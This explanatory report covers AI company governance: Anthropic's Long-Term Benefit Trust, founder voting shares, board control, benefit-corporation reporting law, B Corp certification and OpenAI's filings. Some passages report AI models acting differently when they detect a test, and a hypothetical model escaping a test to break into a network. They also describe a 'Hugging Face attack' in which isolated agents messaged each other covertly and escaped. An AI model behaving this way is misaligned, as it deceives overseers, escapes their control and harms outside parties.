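The LTBT is also not a charity, so no state attorney general supervises it as one. Its agreement allows enforcement by Anthropic and by groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. People who own no Anthropic stock cannot enforce the trust. The trustees are therefore accountable to the same parties whose pursuit of profit they are supposed to moderate. A large stockholder could in theory sue the trustees for neglecting safety, but would have a stronger financial reason to sue them for being too cautious.

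Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, as the directors of many nonprofits do. Before electing a successor, the trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views. Anthropic's board chose the original five trustees after a year-long search.

### The 2023 design and what became of it

Anthropic had planned something like the trust early on. Its 2021 investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which was due to elect its first director in 2023. Meanwhile, the company looked for weaknesses in the plan, and it replaced the committee with the LTBT before the committee had elected anyone.

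The new design created Class T stock, which only the trust could hold. Anthropic's board then had five seats. The trust would elect one director at first, then two, then three as time passed or the company raised set amounts of money, giving it a majority within four years. Investors in that year's funding round and later ones received a seat of their own. Anthropic wanted a gradual start partly so it could correct mistakes and partly because it believed young companies work best with few people to satisfy.

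Class T stock also gives the trust advance notice of some major decisions. According to the forum writer loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model or most of the company's shares. Notice does not give the trust a veto, so trustees who dislike a plan have to persuade the directors or replace them before it goes ahead. Under the terms that Anthropic and its lawyers have described, the trust could block a decision only through the directors it elects, although Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, credits the trust itself with power to block important decisions.

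The board had grown to seven seats by October 2026. Common stockholders elected Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, its president. Holders of preferred stock, mostly investors, elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust elected the other four directors.

The trust had trouble keeping all four of its board seats filled. Jay Kreps joined the board in 2024 and resigned in May 2026. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, held two more of the seats. The trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, on 14 April 2026, so all four served together for less than seven weeks. Kreps's seat was still vacant on 7 October, which left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders. The charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties, so the vacancy gave him the deciding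 vote if the board split evenly.

Of the original five trustees, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remained when Anthropic filed for its listing. The other trustees were then Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, with one seat vacant. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Stubbs had joined that same month, as the company prepared for a listing that would put growing pressure on its governance.

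### A special share for the founders

Anthropic made its biggest change to this structure just before the listing. In September it asked stockholders to give Dario Amodei and six other founders voting control over most corporate matters, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before. Anthropic's prospectus describes the resulting structure, which has five classes of stock.

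| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other stockholders | One per share; 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | The founders' company (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| T | The LTBT (one share) | Elects the trust's directors | None |
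| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |

Founders often keep control when a technology company goes public. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Founders' power usually comes from shares that are also worth money, so they lose votes if they sell or give away too many. The Class F share separates votes from money completely. It carries 50.1% of the general vote no matter how many other shares Anthropic issues or how few the founders own.

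The seven founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, which together make up roughly 10% of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which would reduce their combined stake to about 2% but leave the 50.1% vote unchanged. Each would still have shares worth about $4 billion at the offering price of $83. Giving shares away doesn't necessarily mean giving up their votes, either. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities. The documents filed with the prospectus also cap Amazon's stake at 12%.

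The founders hold the Class F share through a limited liability company. Besides the two Amodeis, its members are Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jack Clark. Dina (2026) pointed out in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that Mann, whom Anthropic also calls a co-founder, is not a member.

### What happens when the public votes against the founders

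Suppose stockholders propose that Anthropic publish more about its safety tests. The founders cast the Class F vote against the proposal, but holders of 90% of the Class A shares vote for it. For simplicity, assume that every stockholder votes.

The supporters have 90% of Class A's 49.9%, or 44.9% of the total vote. The opponents have the founders' 50.1% and the other 5.0%, or 55.1%, so the proposal fails. Even if every Class A share supported it, it would fail by 50.1% to 49.9%. Anthropic warns investors in the prospectus that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of stockholder votes.

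The founders have this power only if most of them agree. If they can't reach a majority, the Class F share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the other stockholders decide the outcome. In the example, the proposal would then pass by 90% to 10%. Deadlocks won't happen often, since seven people voting yes or no cannot tie unless somebody abstains. If one founder left, a three-to-three tie would become possible.

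The Class F share expires once the company that holds it has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Until then, its voting power does not shrink as founders leave. If only three were left, two of them could together cast the full 50.1%.

After the share expires, Class A holders will decide general stockholder votes. The board will then split into three groups serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. A hostile buyer therefore could not replace the whole board at one annual meeting, and buying Class A shares would not give it the trust's seats. The Class T share has no expiry date, so the trust should become more powerful as the founders depart. Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone not committed to its mission gets that share. Directors would still have to follow the charter's public-benefit provisions,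 though PBC law gives them wide freedom in how they do so.

### Three seats or four

Reports differ on how many directors the trust controls after the listing. Stokel-Walker puts it at four of seven. Ortutay, citing the prospectus, reports that the trust directly elects three and that other stockholders, a group in which the founders have a majority, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

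Both counts are reasonable. On the cover of the prospectus, Anthropic states that the trust "generally" elects and removes the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the authorised board, so four of the seven seats are Class T. But "generally" allows for the exception Ortutay describes. The trust can fill and empty three seats on its own, but it can fill the fourth only with someone the committee accepts. Three is therefore the relevant count for judging whether the trust could win a serious dispute with the founders.

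The exception appears to be new, because in the charter that loops examined in October, the trust elected all four directors without needing a committee's consent. If so, the trust lost its guaranteed majority through the listing. But an unpublished voting agreement may already have limited the trust's choices, which would make the loss smaller than it looks.

The founders don't have a secure majority either. They can elect three directors and reject a candidate for the seventh seat, but they can't fill it with someone the trust hasn't nominated. On paper, the seventh director is someone both sides have accepted to settle disputes between them. Nasdaq usually requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies where one holder controls the board. Anthropic has used that exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a founder, on its nominating committee, where she helps decide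 who fills the seventh seat.

### When the trust wants a different board

Suppose Anthropic has a new model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The trustees think its safeguards are too weak. All seven directors want to release it anyway.

The trustees cannot order the company to wait. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic explicitly denies them authority over daily management or strategy in its prospectus. They can advise the directors, and if that fails, they can remove the three they control and elect replacements who share their concerns. If the board then votes again, the release still wins by four votes to three.

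The trustees need the seventh seat to change the result. They ask the nominating committee to consent to removing the director who holds it, but the committee refuses and the release goes ahead.

The outcome would have been different if the seventh director, perhaps chosen years earlier, had agreed with the trustees. Once the trust had replaced its other three directors, the board would have voted four to three to delay the release, and the founders could not have removed the seventh director without the trust.

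An empty seventh seat would favour the founders. The remaining directors would split three against three, and if the tie-breaking rule survived the listing, Dario Amodei would break the tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The committee could keep the seat empty for longer by rejecting the trust's nominees.

Even a trust with four secure seats might struggle to stop a release. The replacement directors would owe their duties to Anthropic, not to the trustees, and might decide, after studying the evidence, that releasing the model was right. The trustees would also need to learn of the problem in time to find three suitable people. It is also unclear whether the directors would vote on the release. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit requirement that the board make such decisions.

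### Who can change or end the trust

The 2023 design allowed three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was to rise over time, as Anthropic gained experience with the trust and the stakes grew.

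Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe". It pointed out that people rarely get something so new right the first time, and that a body nobody could overrule would be dangerous if its members turned out to be foolish. But the failsafe also lets the people with the most to gain from profit weaken the trust if enough of them agree.

The charter contained no such override when loops examined it in October 2026. It allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary shares, but only with the consent of the trust and of large majorities of several classes of stock. loops inferred that the failsafe must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. The voting agreement, which may restrict how the trust chooses directors, was not public either. Outsiders had the charter, Anthropic's 2023 explanation and its lawyers' summary. loops wanted Anthropic to publish both agreements immediately,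 but thought it might do so as part of the listing.

On 22 October, The Wall Street Journal still described the trust's rules as undisclosed. Four days later, Anthropic filed its prospectus with 33 supporting documents. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. On the prospectus cover, Anthropic describes the employees' Class E stock only as voting on certain limited matters.

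OpenAI's employees, who had no vote, got Sam Altman reinstated in 2023 by threatening to quit. At Anthropic, staff who sided with the founders would also have a legal route.

The founders cannot overrule the trust alone. If they proposed something reckless, the staff might refuse to help, since many people join Anthropic because they care about safety. But employees who own stock would also have a financial reason to vote for it. Whether their vote protects the trust depends on which motive is stronger when a lot of money is at stake.

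### The case for the trust

Anthropic and its lawyers claim less for the trust than its reputation might suggest. The company called it an experiment it was not yet ready to recommend to others. Morley and his co-authors call it "a kind of modest experiment" and emphasise that the trustees work closely with the company.

The best argument for the trust is that it can change directors' behaviour without removing anyone. A director elected by the trust can vote for a costly delay without fearing angry stockholders, because they have no say in whether the director stays. Anthropic expected this to improve the most important decisions, and expected the trustees' expertise to improve the board's judgment before any dispute arose.

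The Class F share extends the same protection to the whole board. As long as the founders held that share and wanted to keep Anthropic's mission, activist investors could not override it the way they overrode Etsy's. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

The founders have given some evidence for this. In a letter to investors, they describe holding back their most capable model until they had satisfactory safeguards, at a substantial cost in revenue. An executive who wanted only to raise the share price would probably have acted differently, though a company that sells to banks and drug makers also has commercial reasons to look careful.

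All these protections are against outside investors, so they work well if the founders are more cautious than the market. If the founders themselves want to take a dangerous risk, the Class F share protects them from everyone except the trust, which has only three secure seats.

### The case against it

Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, thinks the trust has limited power to hold Anthropic to account. He told Ortutay that the trustees cannot determine the everyday decisions of directors or managers. If they disagree with those decisions, they must go to the trouble of removing directors, and "they may not be able to remove a majority".

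Gadinis (2026), a Berkeley Law professor, also doubts that shielding directors from investors is enough. The trust and the PBC form may let directors ignore a falling share price, but directors can act only on problems they know about. Gadinis therefore considers monitoring the weakest part of Anthropic's approach. In the prospectus, the company warns that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, and that it does not monitor every use of them. It also warns that it may lose sight of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. Trustees rely on Anthropic's managers for information, so they are even less likely to see a problem that the managers miss.

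Mowshowitz objects that the choice of trustees makes the LTBT look like a body for good governance, not one for AI safety. The list of trustees supports this. In 2023 they included Paul Christiano, who had founded a research centre devoted to aligning AI with human intentions and has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. None of the four trustees at the time of the filing had made a career in AI safety research. But Fontaine and Stubbs know a lot about national security, and Bernanke has run an institution that must resist political and financial pressure. The trust's main job is to choose directors, for which judgment about people may matter more than technical knowledge. The lack of safety researchers would be a more serious weakness if the trustees had to decide for themselves whether a model's safety tests were adequate.

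Frazier calls choosing five people for such consequential work "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, which in his view could preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Each group of trustees has since chosen the next after consulting the company, so the founders' influence may have outlasted their formal role. The one-year terms add to the risk, because a trustee who falls out with the others can lose the position quickly.

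In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (2026), Frazier and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School discuss what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Tallarita studies unequal voting rights and companies that promise to serve people other than stockholders. Parts of Anthropic's structure are hard to undo, since the Class T share never expires and any change needs the agreement of several parties. But this durability comes from giving a few people power that others find hard to remove, and the structure does not require those people to put safety first.

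The criticisms of the trust's seats and its secrecy are the strongest, because Anthropic could have avoided both problems. It could have left the trust with four secure directors and still given the founders control over other votes. It could also have published the trust agreement in 2023. The drafters may have had good reasons for these terms, but a company that asks the public to trust an independent body should expect people to want to read that body's rules.

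### What the trust is known to have done

As far as is publicly known, the LTBT has used its main power only to choose directors. There is no public record of it removing a director, or of a dispute between the trustees and the company.

When Anthropic filed for the listing, the trust's appointees held important positions on the board. Hastings was the lead independent director, and Narasimhan and Liddell made up the safety and risk committee. The trust, rather than investors, had therefore chosen the directors most directly responsible for safety, which is roughly what Anthropic intended.

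The trustees also contributed a closing commentary to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year. The commentary lets them criticise Anthropic publicly without removing anyone, provided the company publishes what they write.

Much less is public about the trust's influence than about the influence of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, whose chair testified under oath that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. Anthropic's founders describe their decision to hold back a model as the company's, so it is evidence about Anthropic's managers, not the trust. The trustees may have influenced that decision privately, or may never have needed to. Few public traces would be left by a trust that worked by changing directors' incentives, or by one that had no effect.

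### The Public Benefit Fund

Eight days before it filed the prospectus, Anthropic announced a plan to put 5% of its stock into a fund for the public benefit. The fund received 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at the offering price. Anthropic could use the money to donate to nonprofits or support its mission in other ways. The second purpose is broad, because a company that believes its products benefit humanity could describe much of its ordinary work as part of its mission.

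Anthropic owns the fund, so it decides how to spend the money unless it delegates that decision. The LTBT has no general authority over Anthropic's strategy and would have to influence the spending through the directors it elects. This differs greatly from the OpenAI Foundation, a separate charity whose own board decides how to spend its wealth, even if most of its directors also sit on the OpenAI company's board.

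While the fund keeps its shares, they give no one more control of Anthropic, because Class N stock has no general vote. If the fund transferred them to an unaffiliated charity, they would generally become Class A shares with one vote each. As long as the founders' share exists, those votes would still be part of the 49.9% that all Class A holders split.

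## What benefit corporations and certified B Corps must report

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all describe their purpose as benefiting humanity. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, finds their mission statements remarkably similar, despite their different legal forms. Judging whether the legal form makes a difference therefore requires knowing what the companies have done. Public-benefit corporations must by law report on this, but Delaware's requirement is weak.

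### Delaware's benefit statement

Section 366 of Delaware's corporation law requires a PBC to give its stockholders a benefit statement at least once every two years. The statement covers how the company has promoted the public benefit named in its charter and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. It must include the board's objectives, the board's standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did.

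Because the board chooses both the objectives and the standards, it can set a test that the company will easily pass. Suppose an AI company's board sets the objective of testing every model for dangerous abilities before release, and measures this by the share of released models that its staff tested. Over two years the company releases ten models, tests all ten and reports a success rate of 100%. In the same period, one of its unreleased models escapes from a test and breaks into another company's network. The board could leave the break-in out of the statement because its chosen measure doesn't cover accidents during testing.

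A board might choose poor standards without meaning to hide anything. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told Ortutay that people in Silicon Valley's "echo chambers" really think their work is good for humanity. She said someone immersed in that environment might not ask the right questions about how to measure public benefit.

Delaware does not require a PBC to publish the statement, file it with the state or have an outsider check it. Under Section 366, a company's charter or bylaws can require it to report more often, make the statement public, or use a third party's standard or certification.

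The section sets no penalty for a company that never produces a statement. A stockholder could ask a court to order one, and the 2% ownership threshold probably wouldn't apply, since it covers suits over the balancing duty. But few stockholders would pay a lawyer to obtain a document whose contents the board controls.

Directors take a greater legal risk by lying in the statement than by leaving things out. In *Malone v. Brincat* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors who knowingly give stockholders false information about the business can breach their fiduciary duties, even if they are not asking stockholders to vote.

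### The model law and California's version

B Lab's model law, which most states with benefit corporations have followed to some degree, is much more demanding. It requires a benefit corporation to report every year, normally within 120 days of the end of its financial year. The corporation must send the report to its stockholders and post it on its public website, though it may leave out directors' pay and confidential financial information.

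The report must describe how the company pursued its public benefit, how far it succeeded, and anything that hindered it. The company must also assess its overall social and environmental performance against a third-party standard. That standard must come from an organisation that is independent of the company and publishes its criteria, so the board in the AI company example could no longer set its own standard.

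Under the model law, a benefit corporation can choose whose standard to use and assess its own performance against it. The law does not require anyone to audit or certify the assessment. B Lab offers a free assessment that companies can use to comply. Its standard is a reasonable choice for many businesses, but B Lab gains influence from a law that requires companies to choose one.

California's version took effect in 2012 and keeps the main elements: an annual report, publication on the company's website and a third-party standard. It doesn't apply to OpenAI Group or Anthropic, which are based in San Francisco but incorporated in Delaware.

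Stockholders and directors can go to court if a California benefit corporation fails to report. A judge can order the company to comply, but the company does not owe damages for failing to create a public benefit. Minnesota has a stronger sanction. A public benefit corporation there can lose that status if it doesn't file its report with the state each year. Because the reports go to the state, officials can easily see which companies have not filed.

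### How many companies comply

In states without such a check, many early benefit corporations ignored the requirement. *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), by the law professor J. Haskell Murray, found that fewer than 10% of the companies it examined had published the required report.

Murray's count may partly reflect the kind of company that adopted the form early. Most benefit corporations are small, and a business whose two owners work together has little reason to write them a report. Some founders may not have known about the duty to report. A company could also have sent a report to its stockholders without posting it, although that would still have broken the publication rule.

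The figure is more than ten years old, and it is weak evidence of how a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would behave. Such a company has lawyers to track its deadlines, and journalists would notice if it missed one. Murray's result is better evidence that a legal duty to publish does not make companies publish when no official checks and no one is penalized.

Nobody could properly repeat the count for Delaware, because a PBC there can comply fully without publishing its statement. A PBC with no statement on its website may have broken the law, or it may have sent every stockholder a careful report.

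Nevada also requires benefit corporations to publish an annual report. xAI was a benefit corporation there, but it gave up that status, which ended any duty to publish future reports.

### The B Corp certificate

A company becomes a benefit corporation or PBC by filing a charter with a state. It becomes a certified B Corp by passing B Lab's assessment and paying an annual fee, with no government involvement. People often confuse the two, partly because B Lab promotes both. B Lab requires certified companies to commit legally to considering people other than stockholders, which for a Delaware corporation generally means becoming a PBC. A PBC does not have to seek certification.

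Until recently, B Lab certified companies using a points system. A company answered a long questionnaire about its governance, workers, community, environment and customers, and B Lab's analysts checked the answers against documents. Certification required at least 80 out of about 200 points. According to B Lab, the median score for ordinary businesses that took the assessment was about 51. B Lab published each certified company's total and its score in each of the five areas, and companies had to qualify again every three years.

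Under this system, a company could make up for weakness in one area with strength in another. A business with generous pay and excellent community programmes might pass despite doing little about its pollution.

In April 2025 B Lab introduced standards that replace the points total with minimum requirements on seven topics:

- purpose and stakeholder governance
- climate action
- human rights
- fair work
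- environmental stewardship and circularity
- justice, equity, diversity and inclusion
- government affairs and collective action

The requirements for B Corp certification vary with a company's size and industry. A company can no longer offset failure on one topic with good performance on another. Certification now lasts five years, with a check after three years. Companies that are already certified move to the new standards when they renew.

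A company can lose its certification by failing to renew it or by no longer meeting the requirements. B Lab also investigates complaints. In July 2024 it withdrew certification from four agencies of the advertising group Havas, after other B Corps and campaigners objected to the group's work for the oil company Shell. Withdrawal is a more direct sanction than any in Delaware's PBC law, and complaints from people who own no shares in the company can lead to it.

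Dr. Bronner's, a soap maker with one of the highest scores of any B Corp, announced in February 2025 that it would give up its certification. It objected that B Lab had certified large multinationals and their subsidiaries, including the coffee company Nespresso, despite what it regarded as serious problems in their supply chains. In its view, these companies were benefiting from the reputation of smaller B Corps with higher standards.

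B Lab says it cannot change how business works without including large companies, and it has presented the 2025 standards as demanding more of all of them. The new standards address the problem of companies trading one area off against another. But B Lab still has a conflict of interest, because it collects fees from the companies it certifies, and larger companies pay more. The Havas decision is some evidence that B Lab will give up fees to protect its standards, though giving up a few advertising agencies is easier than giving up a multinational.

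No frontier AI developer is known to hold B Corp certification. It would be of limited use in judging one, because none of its seven topics deals specifically with the dangers of advanced AI. A developer could treat its workers well, cut its emissions and lobby openly while releasing a model that helped criminals break into hospitals' computer systems. Unlike Delaware's benefit statement, though, certification would give outsiders a way to complain and a public judgment that the company's board didn't write.

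### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic released a public benefit report in 2026 and plans to release one every year. This is more than Delaware requires under section 366, which calls for a report only every second year and only to stockholders.

The closing commentary by the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust is the closest thing to an outside check in Anthropic's reporting. It is weaker than an audit because the trustees depend on Anthropic for their information, but they can remove some of the directors, which no auditor can do. If the trustees wrote that they had asked for safety data and not received it, investors and journalists would take notice. If they praised the company every year, the commentary would be harder to interpret.

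Because Anthropic's purpose is broadly worded, its board has wide leeway in deciding what to measure, as experts told Ortutay. The board could judge progress by the number of safety tests the company runs, the number of serious accidents, the money it gives away or the diseases its models help to treat.

Some of these measures would be much more useful than others. A company may run more safety tests because it has become more careful or because it is releasing more models. Reported accidents can rise if the company becomes less careful or gets better at detecting them. A reader would need several years of consistently defined figures to tell these explanations apart, but Section 366 does not stop a board from changing its standards between statements.

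Annual reporting is also only a plan, and unless Anthropic's charter or bylaws require a public report every year, a later board could fall back on the legal minimum. That threatens openness less now that Anthropic is listed on the stock market. When it was private, it could keep a benefit statement among its investors. Now it has to give the statement to anyone who owns even one share, so the statement will soon become public.

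It is hard to know how much of this reporting is due to the PBC form. Ortutay notes that Google and Microsoft, both ordinary corporations, regularly update the public on their efforts to develop AI responsibly. They can stop whenever they like, while Anthropic must still give its stockholders a statement every two years. But section 366 does not require publication, yearly reports or the trustees' commentary, which are the parts of Anthropic's reporting most useful to the public.

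### OpenAI's missing report

OpenAI Group has a stricter reporting duty than PBC law requires. In an agreement with the California Attorney General's Office, it promised "fully public reports at least annually" that demonstrate progress toward its mission. It must also give its stockholders the ordinary benefit statement, with the first due by late October 2027.

| | Delaware benefit statement | Model law and California | OpenAI Group's annual report |
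|---|---|---|---|
| How often | Every two years | Every year | Every year |
| Who receives it | Stockholders | Stockholders and the public | The public |
| Who sets the standard | The board | A third party chosen by the company | Nobody; the agreement has no standard |
| Outside check | None | None required | None required |
| Who can act if it is missing | Stockholders | Stockholders and directors | California's attorney general |

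The restructuring took effect in late October 2025, so Not For Private Gain expected the first report about a year later. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of it.

OpenAI could argue that it isn't late, because its agreement with the California Attorney General's Office sets no deadline for the first report. The agreement does set one for appointing a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board, which had to happen "within one year of the Recapitalization". OpenAI might read "annually" as once per calendar year, or as requiring a report on 2026 after the year has ended. The natural reading is that a company that must report at least annually should do so within its first year, but the drafters could have removed the doubt by using the same one-year wording for the reports.

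OpenAI might also claim that it has already reported, because the agreement doesn't specify a title, length or contents, and the company publishes a great deal about its products and safety work. But a collection of blog posts would be a poor substitute for a report meant to let people see, in one place, whether the company is keeping to its mission.

OpenAI has reasons to be cautious about publishing the report now. California's lawyers could use any admission in it as evidence in the state's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, and the company is preparing to sell shares to the public. These pressures may explain a delay, but the agreement makes no exception for years when the news is bad.

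OpenAI Group promised a report that must "demonstrate" progress. It could satisfy the literal terms of that promise by describing scientific discoveries and new users, without mentioning an escaped agent. Under the model law, a benefit corporation must also describe what hindered its progress.

### What critics wanted to know

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain listed eight topics for the report to cover. Most concern how the Foundation supervises the company, because the campaigners consider this perhaps the most important safeguard in OpenAI's structure. The public has only partial information on these topics without the report.

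| What the campaigners asked OpenAI to explain | What the public knows |
|---|---|
| Which decisions count as "safety and security" | OpenAI has not published its interpretation |
| When the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has used its authority | It formally asked for two delays; the models and dates are secret |
| What resources the committee has | No known staff of its own |
| How the committee learns of safety incidents | It was to oversee the Hugging Face investigation; its earlier role is unknown |
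| How directors on both boards handle divided loyalties | They must attend annual training |
| How OpenAI would stop competing and help a safer project | The OpenAI Charter contains the promise, but no plan is public |
| Whether a listing would affect the Foundation's control | The Foundation must consent to major changes; the committee's contract is secret |
| How the board decides which directors are independent | The board makes the decision; its standard is unpublished |

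The first two topics depend on each other. The campaigners want to know, for example, whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. If OpenAI classes military contracts as ordinary business, the committee may have had no right to review it. If such contracts count as safety and security matters, the committee should have had a say, and the company's directors should have ignored the revenue. OpenAI could clear up much of this by publishing the contract terms that give the committee its approval right.

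The campaigners ask for figures on the committee's resources, not general descriptions. A statement that the committee receives "appropriate support" could mean one part-time assistant or a team of 30 researchers. If OpenAI reported the committee's staff numbers and budget each year, readers could see whether support grew as the models became more dangerous.

To answer questions about incidents well, a report could list when staff discovered each warning sign and when the committee heard about it. If the committee usually heard within a day or two, it would be well informed. In the Hugging Face incident, according to Not For Private Gain, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began exchanging messages on an improvised message board on 12 May. Employees noticed the messages that month but did not understand their significance. OpenAI publicly disclosed the attack on 21 July. If the committee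 heard about the message board only after the attack, it had missed about two months of warnings.

OpenAI would have good reason to leave out some details. An exact account of how the agents escaped could help someone repeat the attack, and naming an employee who missed a warning could discourage others from reporting their mistakes. The company could still publish the dates.

The question about stopping and helping a competitor concerns a promise that is central to OpenAI's claim to be unusual. In the OpenAI Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General's Office requires OpenAI Group to publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. Not For Private Gain calls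 on the company to confirm that it still stands by the promise and to describe any preparations.

Keeping OpenAI's promise to help another project that is safe and close to AGI would cost investors more than almost any other safety decision. OpenAI could also easily avoid keeping it, because the company would decide whether a project was close enough to AGI and safe enough to qualify. A report could make the promise more credible by stating in advance who would make that judgment and what evidence would count. Otherwise, the company would have to work out the rules when it had the most to lose from applying them.

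Sam Altman is an OpenAI employee, so the board cannot count him as independent, whatever his outside investments. The *OpenAI Report Card* puts his personal stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion, including roughly $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, from which OpenAI has discussed buying power. Independence is harder to judge for directors with outside business ties to OpenAI, such as Bret Taylor and Adam D'Angelo. If the board counts them as independent, it should publish its reasons.

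OpenAI agreed to give the California Attorney General's Office timely information about its operations and its progress toward its mission before their regular private meetings, so state officials may already have some information that the public does not have. If the state considers the public report overdue, it can take OpenAI to court under the agreement.

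## What tax-exempt organisations must file

OpenAI Group has not yet published the annual report it promised, but its parent, the OpenAI Foundation, has a legal duty to report. The Foundation is a tax-exempt charity, so it must file Form 990, the annual return for US tax-exempt organisations, with the IRS. The form has fixed questions and a deadline. An officer signs it under penalties of perjury, and anyone may read it. Anthropic and its trust do not file a Form 990 because neither is a charity.

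The IRS designed the form for organisations that raise money and spend it on charitable work. It is much less informative about a charity whose most important activity is controlling a company.

### Who can read a return, and when

Federal law requires a charity to let anyone inspect its three most recent returns and its original application for tax exemption. Unless the charity posts these documents online, it must also supply copies, charging no more than the cost of copying and postage. Public charities may black out their donors' names.

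The return for a calendar year is due the following May, but a charity can get six more months by asking. OpenAI uses nearly all of that extension. Sam Altman signed its *Form 990 (2023)* (2024) on 13 November 2024 and its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 on 17 November 2025, which was the deadline because the 15th fell on a Saturday.

An event in January can therefore go unreported in the returns for more than 22 months. OpenAI's 2024 return was out of date when Altman signed it, because it described a capped-profit structure that OpenAI had abolished three weeks earlier. OpenAI can wait until November 2027 to file its return for 2026, the year of the Hugging Face attack.

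States add their own requirements. A charity operating in California must register with the attorney general and renew the registration every year, which involves sending in its Form 990 and answering further questions. If its revenue, excluding government grants, reaches $2 million, it must also have an independent accountant audit its accounts, and must make them available to the public. OpenAI's nonprofit reported revenue of $691,271 for 2024, below that threshold. An accountant compiled or reviewed its accounts that year but did not audit them.

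### What OpenAI told the IRS

The 2024 return shows what a reader can expect from each part of the form.

| Part of Form 990 | Subject | OpenAI's answers for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Parts I and III | Mission and main activities | Ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity; grants and the company's research |
| Part VI | Board, policies and records | Nine directors, eight of them independent; policies on conflicts of interest and whistleblowers |
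| Part VII and Schedule J | Pay of directors and officers | $12,933 from the nonprofit; about $1.55 million from related companies |
| Parts VIII to X | Income, spending and assets | Revenue of $0.7 million, spending of $7.8 million, assets of $14.7 million |
| Schedule A | Status as a public charity | Gifts made up 86.75% of its support over five years |
| Schedule I | Grants to US organisations | 22 grants, worth $7.6 million |
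| Schedule L | Dealings with insiders | None to report |
| Schedule R | Related organisations | 13 companies and partnerships, with no financial figures |

The grants are the clearest part of the filing because Schedule I gives the recipient, amount and purpose of each one. About $4.9 million of the $7.6 million went to research on "superalignment", OpenAI's term for keeping control of AI systems much smarter than people. Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley each received $950,000.

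The balance sheet is misleading by comparison, although OpenAI may have followed the accounting rules exactly. It lists $14.7 million in assets, almost all cash, and no value for the nonprofit's interest in the company that makes ChatGPT. Less than two months after the end of 2024, Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets.

The newest return covers 2025, and The New York Times reported on it on 1 December 2026. According to the extracts in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the Foundation ended that year with about $140.2 billion of equity in the company and rights to about $26.8 billion more in shares. *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes those rights as warrants. If they are, the return gives a value for warrants that OpenAI had previously called only "significant".

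These figures make the Foundation the largest charity in the United States by assets. It reached that size through the restructuring rather than donations. The restructuring replaced its claim on very distant profits with shares, which have a price and appear on its balance sheet.

The section on pay shows that the company pays the nonprofit directors who supervise it. Companies normally pay their own directors, but these directors were supposed to represent the public. Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Sue Desmond-Hellmann each received $140,000 from related companies and worked an average of five hours a week for the nonprofit. Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, received $53,494 and also averaged five hours.

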